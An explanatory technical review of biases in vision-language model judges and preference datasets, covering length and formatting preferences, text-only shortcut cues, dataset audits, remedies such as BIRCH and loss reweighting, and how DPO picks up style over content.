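Researchers began systematically testing vision-language models as judges in 2024, with the benchmark MLLM-as-a-Judge. It contains 4,414 image-instruction pairs from 14 datasets, with answers from six models. A judge scores single answers, compares two or ranks several, and the benchmark checks its decisions against people's.

In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) tested six judges on the 7,756 comparisons in MLLM-as-a-Judge and 1,247 from VL-RewardBench, a collection of harder cases. After correcting human labels they found to be wrong, they gave each judge the same questions and answers with and without the image. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o matched the human choice in 66.5% of comparisons with the image and 65.5% without it. The image raised agreement by no more than about 4 percentage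 points for any judge on either benchmark, and two judges did slightly better without it on MLLM-as-a-Judge.

This alone could mean that most of the comparisons are easy to settle from the text, for instance because one answer misses the question. Zou and colleagues ran a further test to separate cases where the text is a good guide from cases where it misleads. They call an answer more informative the more explanations, facts, context or examples it adds to a minimal reply. GPT-4o decided, without the image, which answer in each pair was more informative, and it agreed with human judgments in 91% and 94% of cases in two samples of 100. The researchers then compared each judge's accuracy on pairs where people preferred the more informative answer with its accuracy on pairs where people preferred the less informative one.

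GPT-4o was right on 85.3% of the first group and 26.3% of the second. The second group may well be harder, but difficulty alone would push accuracy down towards 50%, the result of guessing. GPT-4o instead chose the wrong answer in almost three out of four cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 79.9% and 39.3%. Even Phi-4-multimodal, whose gap was unusually small, scored 68.6% and 39.1%.

The problem is hard to see in overall accuracy because the more informative answer was also the preferred one in 68% of the comparisons. If that share were 50%, GPT-4o's accuracy would be about 56%. The share can easily be lower in a preference dataset than in the benchmark, particularly if the model being trained tends to invent details.

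The judges sometimes overlooked mistakes that they were able to detect. One question asked for the name of a park. One answer said that the picture did not show the name, while the other gave a name and claimed that it was inscribed on a bench. The judge picked the answer with the name, yet when Zou and colleagues asked the same model the question directly, it replied that the name could not be determined.

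The instructions given to judges may partly explain this. Common prompts list accuracy together with helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail, and only accuracy requires looking at the image. A judge can therefore apply most of the criteria by reading only the text, and an invented name on a bench counts as detail.

Informative answers tend to be longer, so Zou and colleagues also checked whether the judges were responding only to length. They had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer in each pair with repetition and wordiness, without adding information, and kept the pairs whose lengths then differed by no more than five words. The gap in accuracy between the two groups fell from 59.0 to 44.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and from 40.6 to 33.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Length therefore accounts for some of the effect, but most of it remains when the answers are about equally long. Balancing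 the lengths in a dataset will not remove the labels in which a judge favored unsupported detail.

### The preference for length differs between judges

*MLLM-as-a-Judge* and VL-RewardBench use human preferences as the standard, but people may themselves prefer longer answers. Questions with a known solution avoid this problem. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduces M-JudgeBench, a benchmark built from such questions, mostly on mathematics, science and other subjects that require reasoning about an image. Several models answered each question repeatedly, and GPT-4.1 extracted their final answers and compared them with the solution.

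The length tests paired a short line of reasoning with a much longer one. In some pairs only the short one reached the correct result, and in others only the long one did. A third test paired a bare correct result, such as "Final Answer: X", with a full but incorrect line of reasoning. The table gives the share of pairs in which each judge picked the correct answer.

| Judge | Correct reasoning is short | Correct reasoning is long | Correct answer is a bare result |
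|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 33.5% | 79.4% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 (chat version) | 42.2% | 76.9% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.2% | 74.5% | 23.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 52.6% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.2% | 52.0% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 76.9% | 40.3% | 3.5% |

GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-4B have similar average accuracy across the first two columns, at 56% and 59%, but GPT-4.1 errs toward long answers and Qwen3-VL-4B toward short ones. The chosen answers in a dataset would therefore tend to be long if GPT-4.1 picked them and short if Qwen3-VL-4B did. A developer who knew only the average accuracies would have no reason to expect this difference.

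The last column shows that Qwen3-VL-4B does not always choose the shorter answer. It favoured short reasoning over long reasoning, but almost never favoured a bare result over reasoning of any kind. The test is harsh, though, because Chen and colleagues used questions on which all of their answering models had failed to produce a correct line of reasoning, so the judges probably could not solve many of them either. When a judge cannot solve a question, choosing an answer that gives reasons over one that gives none is understandable, even if the resulting label is wrong.

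Text-only judges also differ in this way. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five of them on 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. An unbiased judge should call these ties. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the longer answer minus the share in which it picked the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Claude picked the shorter answer only six more times than the longer one, so its preference for brevity is uncertain. The difference between Claude and Llama is much larger, at 28 choices.

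GPT-4o was close to neutral here, and on M-JudgeBench it slightly favoured short reasoning. But on MLLM-as-a-Judge, Zou and colleagues found it 33 percentage points more accurate when the preferred answer was the longer one. The same judge can favour different lengths depending on whether the extra words add apparent information, repeat what is already there or spell out a calculation. It is therefore risky to assume that a judge's length preference on one kind of data holds for another.

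Formatting had a stronger effect than length on most of Soumik's judges. When two answers had the same content but one used Markdown, a simple notation for headings, bold type and lists, four of the five judges clearly favoured the formatted version, with scores between +0.40 and +0.76. The fifth, GPT-4o, scored +0.10. Two people who compared 30 of these pairs preferred Markdown 57% of the time, while the four judges preferred it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. It is an open question whether judges of image descriptions have an equally strong preference, but if they do, a model that tends to write bulleted lists would win comparisons because of its formatting alone.

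All these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. But even judges from the same period disagreed, which is a reason to measure a new judge's preferences before using it.

### Why counting errors favours short answers

A model that judges whole answers can give a higher score for extra detail. The claim-by-claim score in RLAIF-V only deducts points, so adding a claim can't raise an answer's score and may lower it.

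Suppose two answers are equally accurate, with each claim having a 10% chance of being wrong, but one makes 5 claims and the other 12. On average, the first contains $5\times0.1=0.5$ errors and the second $12\times0.1=1.2$. If errors occur independently and the judge finds all of them, the shorter answer has fewer errors in 54% of such pairs, the longer answer has fewer in 15%, and 31% are ties. Once the developer drops the ties, the shorter answer is chosen in 79% of the pairs. Length therefore strongly predicts which answer is chosen, even though every label correctly picks the answer with fewer errors.

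The judge's mistakes add to this. If it wrongly rejects some true claims, an answer with 12 claims will have more false rejections than one with 5. A flawless answer with 12 claims also gets no credit for completeness, so it ties with a flawless answer that makes one claim, and even with "The picture shows some planes", which avoids saying how many there are.

Dividing the number of rejected claims by the total number of claims would make length a much weaker cue, but Yu and colleagues found that it worked worse than the plain count. In the example, both answers would have an expected error rate of 10%, and the shorter one would still win 55% of the pairs that are not ties, because it more often contains no errors. In Yu and colleagues' test, people agreed with 83.3% of the labels produced this way, against 96.7% with the plain count. After training, 27.1% of answers contained an invented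 object, against 13.3% with the count.

These results do not prove that the count is the better measure of quality. The share of answers with at least one invented object also tends to fall when answers make fewer claims, so this test may favor brevity just as the count does. But the share of mentioned objects that were invented also fell, from 13.9% to 7.5%, and shortening answers does not automatically lower that share. Yu and colleagues kept the count and dealt with length separately by removing pairs whose chosen answer was too short.

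A model trained with DPO can also be used to judge answers, since its implicit reward gives any answer a score. Yu and colleagues used this reward to pick the best of 64 answers from LLaVA-1.5. The picked answers were on average 7.7 words shorter than ordinary samples. Dividing each reward by the number of tokens replaced this preference for short answers with a smaller preference for long ones, and the picked answers were then 3.9 words longer on average.

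Whether a length bias favors long or short answers depends on the scoring rule as well as the judge. With the same set of sampled answers, the chosen ones could be mostly long if GPT-4.1 compared whole answers, and mostly short if a model counted errors. Mixing the two kinds of labels would not reliably cancel the biases, because each procedure may dominate for a different kind of question.

### Remedies

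The ablation of claim checking shows that it improves both the labels and the model trained on them. The evidence for the other remedies comes only from tests of the judges. Those tests measure whether verdicts improve, but not whether DPO on those verdicts produces a model that hallucinates less.

Order swapping is the most common precaution. The judge compares the two answers twice, with their positions exchanged the second time. If it picks the same answer both times, that answer wins; otherwise, the result is a tie. Soumik found little position bias, with scores of at most 0.04 for identical answers. On MT-Bench, a set of ordinary text conversations, swapping raised agreement with people by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points, but only the largest gain, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, was statistically significant. On LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal, swapping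 lowered accuracy for all five judges, by as much as 11 points for GPT-4o.

Accuracy fell on LLMBar because swapping turned correct verdicts into ties, which counted as errors. A developer building a preference dataset can drop the ties, which would leave fewer pairs but not add wrong labels. But swapping does not correct for length bias. A judge that favors long answers will pick the long one in either position, and its consistency will make the verdict look reliable.

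Asking the judge to reason step by step before giving its verdict reduced formatting bias more. In Soumik's tests, the preference for Markdown fell from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. None of the strategies he compared reduced the preference for length in every judge.

#### Giving the judge a reference

Judges can often answer a question correctly but then fail to use that knowledge, so Zou and colleagues had the judge first write its own answer and use it as a reference. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 26.3% to 31.8% on pairs where the less informative answer was better, but fell from 85.3% to 80.7% on the other pairs because the judge started rejecting true details just because its own answer did not mention them. Overall accuracy dropped slightly, to 65.1%. Having the judge write a general caption of the image did not help GPT-4o either.

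BIRCH instead builds the reference from the candidate answers. The judge checks both answers against the image, corrects or removes whatever the image does not support, and merges the results into one text. It then compares the original answers with this text. For example, "a Boeing 747" in one answer might become "a commercial airliner whose exact model is unclear" in the reference. Because the reference covers every detail in the candidates, the judge has no reason to reject true details as missing from it.

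With BIRCH, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 66.5% to 75.8%. It rose to 90.1% on pairs where the more informative answer was better, and to 45.3% on pairs where it was not, which is a large gain but still worse than guessing. Across eight judges and two benchmarks, BIRCH raised accuracy by 2.6 to 9.8 percentage points. The smaller gains were mostly in models with weaker vision. BIRCH roughly doubled the time per comparison for the one model that Zou and colleagues timed.

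Because the judge writes the reference itself, it can carry over an error. In one case it kept the figure 5.2 million when the correct number was 5,200 million. In another, the reference was correct, but the judge still picked the more informative answer, which did not answer the question. People can supply a better reference. Yu and colleagues, for example, had annotators correct and extend long image descriptions for a benchmark. But doing this for every image in a large dataset would lose much of the saving that made AI feedback attractive.

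#### Training the judge

A judge trained on existing preference pairs may learn their biases. Chen and colleagues therefore created pairs in which length should not indicate which answer is better. They used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds solutions step by step and explores many branches, to produce short and long examples of both correct and wrong reasoning. They then paired correct with wrong reasoning in all four combinations of length. If these combinations are equally common, favouring short or long answers does not help a judge choose the correct one.

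They fine-tuned six models on about 142,000 existing pairs, including some from RLAIF-V and POVID, then repeated the training with 13,000 of the new pairs added. Across all the length tests, judges trained only on the existing pairs picked the correct answer 23% to 26% of the time, compared with 34% to 46% for judges also trained on the new pairs. Two Qwen models reached 44% and 45% when the new pairs were used for reinforcement learning instead of being added to the fine-tuning data. Accuracy on two older judge benchmarks mostly changed little, and the larger Qwen model improved from 77.2% to 80.8% on VL-RewardBench.

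The improvement on the length tests could mean that the trained judges became more neutral or that they shifted towards short answers. The percentages that Chen and colleagues report for the separate tests imply that the shorter answer is correct in about 80% of the pairs, mainly because the test with bare results is the largest. A judge that always picked the shorter answer would therefore score about 80% without using the picture. Separate accuracies for pairs where the shorter answer is correct and pairs where the longer one is correct would distinguish the two explanations, since a neutral judge should do about equally well on both.

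Even a judge with no length preference finds similar answers harder to tell apart. In Chen and colleagues' main comparison, every judge was less accurate on short lines of reasoning when both came from the same model than when they came from different models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was 73.6% for same-model pairs and 87.2% for different-model pairs, and Qwen3-VL-8B's was 57.7% and 80.8%. Differences in style may have helped the judges recognise the stronger model, or the errors in different-model pairs may have been more obvious. In either case, a developer who samples both answers from one model to avoid differences in style should expect more wrong labels from a judge that compares whole answers.

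## Measuring style and length differences in a dataset

The answering models' writing habits and the judges' preferences both create style and length differences in the finished pairs, which a developer can measure before training. The table lists six ways to do this without using the image, ordered roughly from least to most effort.

| Measurement | What it can detect | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
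| Share of pairs with the longer answer chosen | The direction of a length bias | How large the differences are |
| Signed and absolute length gap | How much the lengths differ, and in which direction on balance | The signed gap hides differences that cancel out; the absolute gap hides their direction |
| Edit distance | How much of the text differs | Whether the differences follow the label |
| Accuracy of a "pick the shorter" rule | How well the direction of the length difference predicts the label | Cues in wording or format |
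| Classifier on style features | Cues in the listed features, such as bold type or hedges | Cues that nobody thought to list |
| Classifier on the full text, without the image | Any cue in the text that the classifier is able to learn | Which cue it has learned, and whether that cue is legitimate |

For a pair $i$, let $d_i$ be the length of the chosen answer minus the length of the rejected one, usually in tokens. The signed length gap is the mean of $d_i$ over the dataset, and the absolute length gap is the mean of $|d_i|$. If the chosen answer is 20 tokens longer in one pair and 20 tokens shorter in the next, the signed gap is 0 and the absolute gap is 20. The accuracy of "pick the shorter" is

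$$P(d_i<0)+\tfrac12\,P(d_i=0)$$

because the rule can only guess when the lengths are equal. An accuracy of 50% means that the direction of the difference does not predict the label. An accuracy of 20% is as bad as one of 80%, since the opposite rule would then be right 80% of the time.

None of the six measurements detects wrong labels. A dataset labelled by coin toss would pass every test, because nothing in the text can predict a random label. Someone still has to check whether people agree with the labels.

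### Five datasets compared

Wadhawan and colleagues measured length and wording in four older datasets and in VaPR, in which a language model edited trusted answers to make them wrong. Their paper does not give signed gaps, so those in the table were calculated from the shares and average differences it reports. For example, the gap for CSR is $0.38\times23-0.62\times29=-9.2$ tokens. The published figures are rounded, so a signed gap could be off by up to about 0.8 tokens.

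| Dataset | Chosen answer longer | Rejected answer longer | Absolute gap (tokens) | Signed gap (tokens, arithmetic) | Edit distance (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaPR | 21% of pairs, by 10 tokens | 79%, by 1 | 3 | +1.3 | 6 |
| RLAIF-V | 45%, by 17 | 55%, by 14 | 15 | 0 | 62 |
| POVID | 24%, by 27 | 76%, by 13 | 16 | −3.4 | 30 |
| HA-DPO | 41%, by 15 | 59%, by 20 | 18 | −5.7 | 49 |
| CSR | 38%, by 23 | 62%, by 29 | 27 | −9.2 | 97 |

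RLAIF-V and POVID have almost the same absolute length gap, but RLAIF-V's differences cancel out across pairs. Always picking the shorter answer would identify the preferred one in only about 55% of RLAIF-V's pairs, compared with 76% of POVID's.

The chosen answer is shorter on average in POVID, HA-DPO and CSR, but not in every dataset. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that the chosen answer was longer in 59.8% of pairs in VLFeedback and 67.8% in RLHF-V, where human annotators corrected a model's answers. For POVID, they report 31.5%, while Wadhawan and colleagues report 24%. The two groups may have measured length in different units or treated ties differently, so an audit should state its unit of length and how it treats ties.

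A dataset's overall average can also hide opposite biases within it. Wadhawan and colleagues analysed answers of up to 100 tokens separately from longer ones. POVID's overall signed gap is −3.4 tokens, but the two groups differ. Among short answers, the rejected one is longer in 90% of pairs and the signed gap is −7.9 tokens. Among long answers, the rejected one is longer in 54% of pairs, but the chosen one is longer on average, with a signed gap of +2.3 tokens (both groups' gaps are calculated). A model can tell a short factual question from a request for a description, so it could learn a different length rule for each. Developers should repeat the audit for each type of question.

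#### Edit distance depends on answer length

CSR's edit distance of 97 words is high partly because all its answers are long. For long answers alone, the distances are 19 words in VaPR, 53 in POVID, 65 in HA-DPO, 76 in RLAIF-V and 97 in CSR, so CSR is less of an outlier. The mix of answer lengths can also change how the datasets rank. RLAIF-V has a larger overall distance than HA-DPO, 62 words against 49, but a smaller one for short answers, 17 against 24.

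Dividing the distance by the number of words in the longer answer makes datasets easier to compare. In the planes example, replacing "four" with "six" changes one word out of eight, or 13%, while the reworded answer about five planes differs in five words out of eight, or 63%. Some of the distance may still come from length, since turning a 10-word answer into a 20-word one takes at least ten insertions.

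Even after this correction, edit distance does not measure bias. Swapping the labels in a random half of the pairs would remove any link between wording and label but leave every distance unchanged. Bias can also be strong when distances are short. If an editing model always replaced the correct number with "six", each edit would change only one word, but the word "six" would identify almost every rejected answer.

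#### Whether the judge caused the bias

A length bias in judge-labelled data may not come from the judge. Human labels for a sample can help to settle this by comparing, as Zou and colleagues did, the judge's accuracy when people preferred the longer answer with its accuracy when they preferred the shorter one. If the two are about equal, a different judge is unlikely to help.

### Ties in VaPR

VaPR has by far the smallest length gaps, yet the comparison lists its rejected answer as longer in 79% of pairs, more often than in POVID. If that is literally true, always picking the shorter answer would be right 79% of the time. The typical difference is a single token, but this rule ignores the size of the difference.

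The figure probably includes ties. The two shares add up to 100% in every dataset, with no separate share for answers of equal length, even though replacing one word with another often leaves the length unchanged. Wadhawan and colleagues print 20 example pairs for questions about objects, colours, sizes and backgrounds. By word count, the answers are equally long in 11 pairs, the chosen answer is longer in 5, and the rejected one is longer in 4. The examples are not a random sample, and answers with the same number of words may differ in tokens, because a rarer word such as "turquoise" may take several. Still, the examples are hard to reconcile with a rejected answer that is strictly longer in four pairs out of five.

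If ties make up a share $t$ of all pairs and the 79% includes all of them, the accuracy of "pick the shorter" is $0.79-t/2$. If ties were as common in the whole dataset as in the printed examples (55%), the rule would be right in about 52% of pairs, little better than chance. The published figures are therefore compatible with either a weak or a strong length cue, and a separate count of ties would show which it is.

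The size of the length difference may also be informative. When VaPR's chosen answer is longer, it is longer by 10 tokens on average, compared with 1 token in the other group. A large difference therefore suggests that the longer answer is the chosen one. A classifier given the difference in tokens could use this, so it is a better test than a rule based only on which answer is longer.

The breakdown for VaPR also contains an error. It lists an average absolute gap of 4 tokens for short answers, 8 for long ones, and 3 overall, but an overall average cannot be smaller than both group averages. The shares and differences listed for short answers give a gap of about 2.1 ($0.19\times7+0.81\times1$), which would be consistent with the overall figure. The 4 is probably a misprint, and correcting it would make VaPR's answers look slightly more alike.

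### Style features that identify the author

A developer can test for style bias by counting features such as bold type, bulleted lists, hedges and common openings in each answer, then training a simple classifier to separate chosen from rejected answers using only those counts.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculated how well a single feature predicts the label when one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one. Suppose that the feature appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen answers and a share $p_r$ of the rejected ones. A rule that always picks the answer with the more telling value of the feature, and guesses if both answers have it or neither does, has an accuracy of

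$$\text{Acc}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

If one model uses bulleted lists in 70% of its answers and the other in 10%, lists alone predict 80% of the labels. Curci and colleagues derived the formula behind this figure for answers that the models write independently, but for a yes-or-no feature it also holds when one answer is an edited copy of the other.

As with length, the overall rates can hide the cue. Suppose model A used lists in 70% of its descriptions and 10% of its answers to counting questions, and model B did the reverse. Their overall rates could be equal, but the presence or absence of a list would still predict 80% of the labels within each type of question.

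Using responses from more models weakens such cues, as long as each model's responses appear among both the chosen and the rejected ones, but it does not remove habits that the better models share, such as writing longer answers.

#### Single pairings against many authors

Curci and colleagues used only text-only models in their experiments. They took prompts from an existing preference dataset, mostly instructions, mathematics and programming tasks, and had two models from the same family write new answers. They labelled the larger model's answer as the chosen one, without using a judge. This follows the delta learning hypothesis, which holds that training needs only a reliable difference in quality between the two answers.

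The larger model's answer was longer in about 82% of pairs for two Qwen3 pairings and in 87% for a Gemma 2 pairing, but in only 48% and 44% for two OLMo 2 pairings. A check of length alone would have found the OLMo 2 data nearly balanced. Curci and colleagues then counted eleven formatting features in answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The features included bold text, lists, boxed results and the marker "####" before the final number, but not length. The researchers trained a classifier on these counts to tell chosen answers from rejected ones, and tested it on new prompts. Its AUROC is the probability that it ranks a randomly selected chosen answer above a randomly selected rejected one, so 50% is guessing. The AUROC was 83% for an OLMo 2 pairing with little length bias and 100% for another pairing.

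DPO worked poorly on the datasets built from single pairings, raising the average benchmark scores of four trained models by only 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points. The gains were 0.5 to 3.8 points on the original dataset, which has answers from many models and labels from a judge. Yet reward accuracy during training was about 27% higher on the single-pairing data, which suggests that the models had learned an easy way to tell the answers apart.

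The original data also differed in having a judge, so Curci and colleagues ran another test without one. They drew the answers from nine models and ranked the models by their benchmark scores. The average gain grew for three of the four trained models, for example from 0.8 to 2.0 points for Gemma 2 2B, but stayed below the gain from the original data. This supports the explanation that a fixed pairing creates harmful cues. The evidence is indirect, because they did not remove the style features and train again, and changing which models write the answers also changes the content.

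The strength of the length cue did not predict which pairing gave the best results. Averaged over the same four models, the gains were about 0.5 points for the Gemma 2 pairing, which had the strongest cue, and 0.0 and 0.1 for the two Qwen3 pairings (arithmetic). The loss that Curci and colleagues used divides each implicit reward by the answer's length, which may have reduced the effect. The study had no images, so one can only infer whether style cues as strong as those in the GSM8K test would do similar damage to a vision-language model.

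#### Separating format from length

Long answers have more room for lists and bold type, so a difference in formatting between chosen and rejected answers may only reflect a difference in length. *BA-DPO* (2026), another text-only study, adjusts for this when comparing trained models: it reweights the rate of Markdown formatting to a common distribution of lengths. To apply the same calculation to a dataset, a developer can sort the answers into length bands, find the share with Markdown in each band separately for chosen and rejected answers, and then average the shares using the same band weights for both sides.

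The reverse check is to keep only pairs of similar length and see which cues still predict the preference. *Style over Substance* (2026) reports this check on 1,625 pairs of emotion descriptions that people had compared. A classifier given only length was right on 56.1% of the pairs, and one also told which model wrote each description was right on 65.8%. On 310 pairs matched for length, the first classifier fell to 40.0%, while the second still reached 64.4%. Matching lengths removed most of what length could predict but hardly affected what model identity could predict. Model identity can predict preferences even when the labels come from humans, since people may also prefer one model's descriptions for their accuracy or style.

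### Hiding the image

A classifier that reads the whole text can find cues that a list of style features leaves out, such as an unusual phrase or a description that the question did not ask for. If this text-only classifier predicts the labels almost as well as a model that also receives the image, the dataset provides little training signal for using the image.

Li, Wen and colleagues ran this test on VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V. They started from InternVL2-8B, an open vision-language model, and replaced its output layer with one that outputs a single score for each answer. For each dataset, they trained one such reward model with the images and another without them. The test pairs shared no images with the training data.

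With images, the reward models picked the chosen answer in 87.1% of VLFeedback's test pairs, 100.0% of POVID's and 87.0% of RLHF-V's. Without images in either training or testing, the figures were 85.4%, 99.5% and 85.5%. When the researchers trained models with images and removed them only for the test, accuracy fell by an average of only 2.8 percentage points, so most of these models' decisions did not depend on the images.

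POVID's result is the most worrying, because its rejected answers are supposed to be wrong about the image. According to Li, Wen and colleagues, a likely cue is that GPT-4V's corruptions often add descriptions unrelated to the question, which a model can learn to associate with the rejected answer. When they slightly reworded one pair to break this association, both the text-only and the ordinary reward model preferred the wrong answer.

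High accuracy without the image does not always mean the data is faulty. VLFeedback's labels also reflect helpfulness and ethics, which do not always depend on the picture. Plausibility is another cue, and it can remain even after careful editing. In one VaPR example, black couches become orange, and in another, a white colour scheme becomes turquoise. Black couches and white rooms are more common, so a text-only classifier might guess the correct answers. Length gaps and edit distances cannot reveal this cue, because the two sides have the same length and almost the same wording.

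Length explained only a small part of the text-only models' accuracy. When Li, Wen and colleagues removed test pairs until the chosen and rejected answers were equally likely to be the longer one, the models became slightly less accurate but still did very well.

#### Testing on another dataset

A cue specific to one dataset should not help identify the chosen answer in another. Li, Wen and colleagues therefore tested each reward model, trained with images, on all three datasets. The table gives the share of pairs in which each model scored the chosen answer higher than the rejected one.

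| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
| POVID | 60.0% | 100.0% | 47.8% |
| RLHF-V | 67.5% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

Average accuracy fell from 91.4% on test pairs from the training dataset to 68.1% on test pairs from the other two datasets. The model trained on POVID was perfect on POVID but no better than guessing on RLHF-V. The opposite length biases of these two datasets may have contributed, but they cannot explain the whole pattern, because VLFeedback's chosen answers also tend to be longer and the model trained on them still transferred very well to POVID.

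VLFeedback is the largest of the three datasets, but its size was not the reason for its better results. When Li, Wen and colleagues cut its training set from 79,000 instructions to 3,000, average accuracy on the other two datasets fell only from 79.3% to 78.8%.

To connect the failures to text cues, they split each unfamiliar test set by whether the corresponding text-only model chose correctly. The models trained with images were on average 39.5 percentage points more accurate on the pairs that the text-only model got right than on the pairs it got wrong. Because the text-only model could not see the images, a gap this large suggests that both kinds of model relied on many of the same cues, though some of the gap could reflect pairs that are difficult for any model.

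#### Giving more weight to pairs that need the image

Li, Wen and colleagues argue that developers cannot find and remove every such cue by hand, and propose using the text-only model during training instead. They train it alongside the main reward model and multiply the main model's loss on each pair by

$$w=\frac{L_t}{L+L_t}$$

where $L$ is the main model's loss on the pair and $L_t$ is the text-only model's loss. If both start at $\log 2$, about 0.69, the weight is 0.5. Once the text-only model has learned to recognise the chosen answer and its loss has fallen to 0.05, the weight drops to 0.07 if the main model's loss has not changed. If the text-only model makes no progress while the main model's loss falls to 0.2, the weight rises to 0.78. Training thus concentrates on pairs that the text does not give away. After training, the developer discards the text-only model.

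The method raised average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 68.1% to 78.5% and lowered it slightly on familiar ones, from 91.4% to 90.2%. Versions of InternVL2 with 2 and 4 billion parameters also improved on unfamiliar data, by 6.4 and 6.8 percentage points. The method may give extra weight to labelling errors, because the text-only model can fail on a wrongly labelled pair just as it does on a pair that needs the image.

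Reweighting also made the reward models more useful for choosing answers. On LLaVA-Bench, a set of open-ended questions about pictures, InternVL2-8B scored 73.3 without selection. When a reward model trained on POVID picked the best of 64 answers, the score fell to 69.6 with the ordinary model but rose to 73.8 with the reweighted one. On MM-Vet, a test of several visual skills, the scores were 43.4 without selection, 39.9 with the ordinary reward model and 44.5 with the reweighted one, both trained on RLHF-V. However, GPT-4o graded all these answers, and its own preference for informative answers may have affected the scores.

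## How DPO learns length and style instead of content

An audit can show that length or wording predicts the labels in a dataset, but not whether DPO will learn to use these cues. DPO can learn them because its loss treats every word of an answer alike. Experiments on text-only and vision-language models show how often this happens and how severe the effect can be.

### What the gradient pushes on

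Training changes the model's weights in small steps along the gradient of the loss. For one pair the loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, and its derivative with respect to the reward margin $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model is frozen, so the margin changes only through the trained model's log-probabilities, which are sums over tokens. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T_w}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})-\sum_{t=1}^{T_l}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})\Big]$$

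where $T_w$ and $T_l$ are the numbers of tokens in the chosen and rejected answers. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, write the gradient out in the same way. A training step raises the probability of every token in the chosen answer and lowers that of every token in the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the weight of the pair, and all its tokens share it. Nothing in the formula singles out the word that makes the rejected answer wrong.

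Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1 and that the chosen answer differs from the rejected one in twenty tokens of style and one token of content. Training shifts the log-probability of each style token by 0.1 in favour of the chosen answer, and that of the content token by 0.5. The margin is then

$$m=0.1\times(20\times0.1+0.5)=0.25$$

Style accounts for four fifths of this margin, although each style token has become only about 11% more probable, compared with 65% for the content token. The loss falls from 0.693 to 0.576, and the weight on the pair falls from 0.5 to 0.44. The loss would have fallen to 0.598 if the model had learned only the style, and to 0.668 if it had learned only the content.

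Individual style tokens often respond weakly to training. The network gives each possible token a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. If a token has probability $p$, a small rise in its score raises its log-probability by $1-p$ times as much. This factor is 0.05 for a style word with probability 0.95 and 0.5 for a number with probability 0.5. But the factors for twenty such style words add up to 1.0, twice the factor for the number.

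Style is also easier to learn because it pushes the model in the same direction from one pair to the next. If one picture shows four planes and the next shows six, a training step that makes "four" more likely helps with the first pair and hurts with the second. Only a change that ties the number to the image helps with both. But a step that makes "There are" more likely helps with every pair whose chosen answer begins that way.

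Once the model separates the two answers by style, little training signal remains for learning the content. The weight on the pair's gradient falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.018 at a margin of 4. By then, the update toward the correct number of planes is 28 times weaker than at the start, even if the model still cannot count them.

This argument shows that a shortcut can lower the loss quickly, but not how much of the margin comes from style in a real training run. That depends on the data and on how the network's shared weights change.

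### The collapse in HA-DPO

The most dramatic failure in a vision-language model comes from *Beyond Hallucinations* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which asked models to describe pictures from Visual Genome, a collection of images with human-written descriptions of many separate regions. GPT-4 checked each sentence of the models' descriptions against the region descriptions, marked it as correct, hallucinated or impossible to judge, and rewrote the hallucinated sentences. At first, the preference pairs used the corrected text as the chosen answer and the model's raw text as the rejected one.

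GPT-4 judged sentences against written annotations, which do not mention everything in a picture. In one example, about a group of skiers, it accepted "a snowy slope" in the first sentence but rejected a later sentence about a snow-covered slope with trees behind it, because no annotation mentioned them. Zhao and colleagues later checked GPT-4's judgments on about 250 sentences while building a test. They found that 88.3% were right with the original annotations and 95.8% were right when people supplied extra facts. Some labels were therefore probably wrong, but these errors do not explain what happened next.

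The chosen and rejected answers had clearly different log-likelihoods, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the difference between GPT-4's writing and the model's own. As DPO training went on, the model's sentences became less fluent, until it could no longer answer questions and just repeated the same word or sentence.

To remove the difference in style, Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rewrite each chosen and rejected description in three new versions, without changing or adding any detail. This produced 6,000 chosen and 6,000 rejected descriptions from 2,000 images. GPT-4 also turned the descriptions into about 10,000 pairs of answers to questions. The log-likelihood distributions of the chosen and rejected texts moved closer together, and the model no longer collapsed.

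The table shows the effect on MiniGPT-4, an early open vision-language model. It gives the number of different four-word sequences in the model's descriptions as a percentage of all four-word sequences, so a low figure means heavy repetition. The model scored 98.0% before preference training.

| $\beta$ | Corrections against raw answers | Both sides rewritten by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25.9% | 90.0% |
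| 0.3 | 62.3% | 93.4% |
| 0.5 | 74.6% | 93.9% |
| 1.0 | 91.8% | 95.4% |

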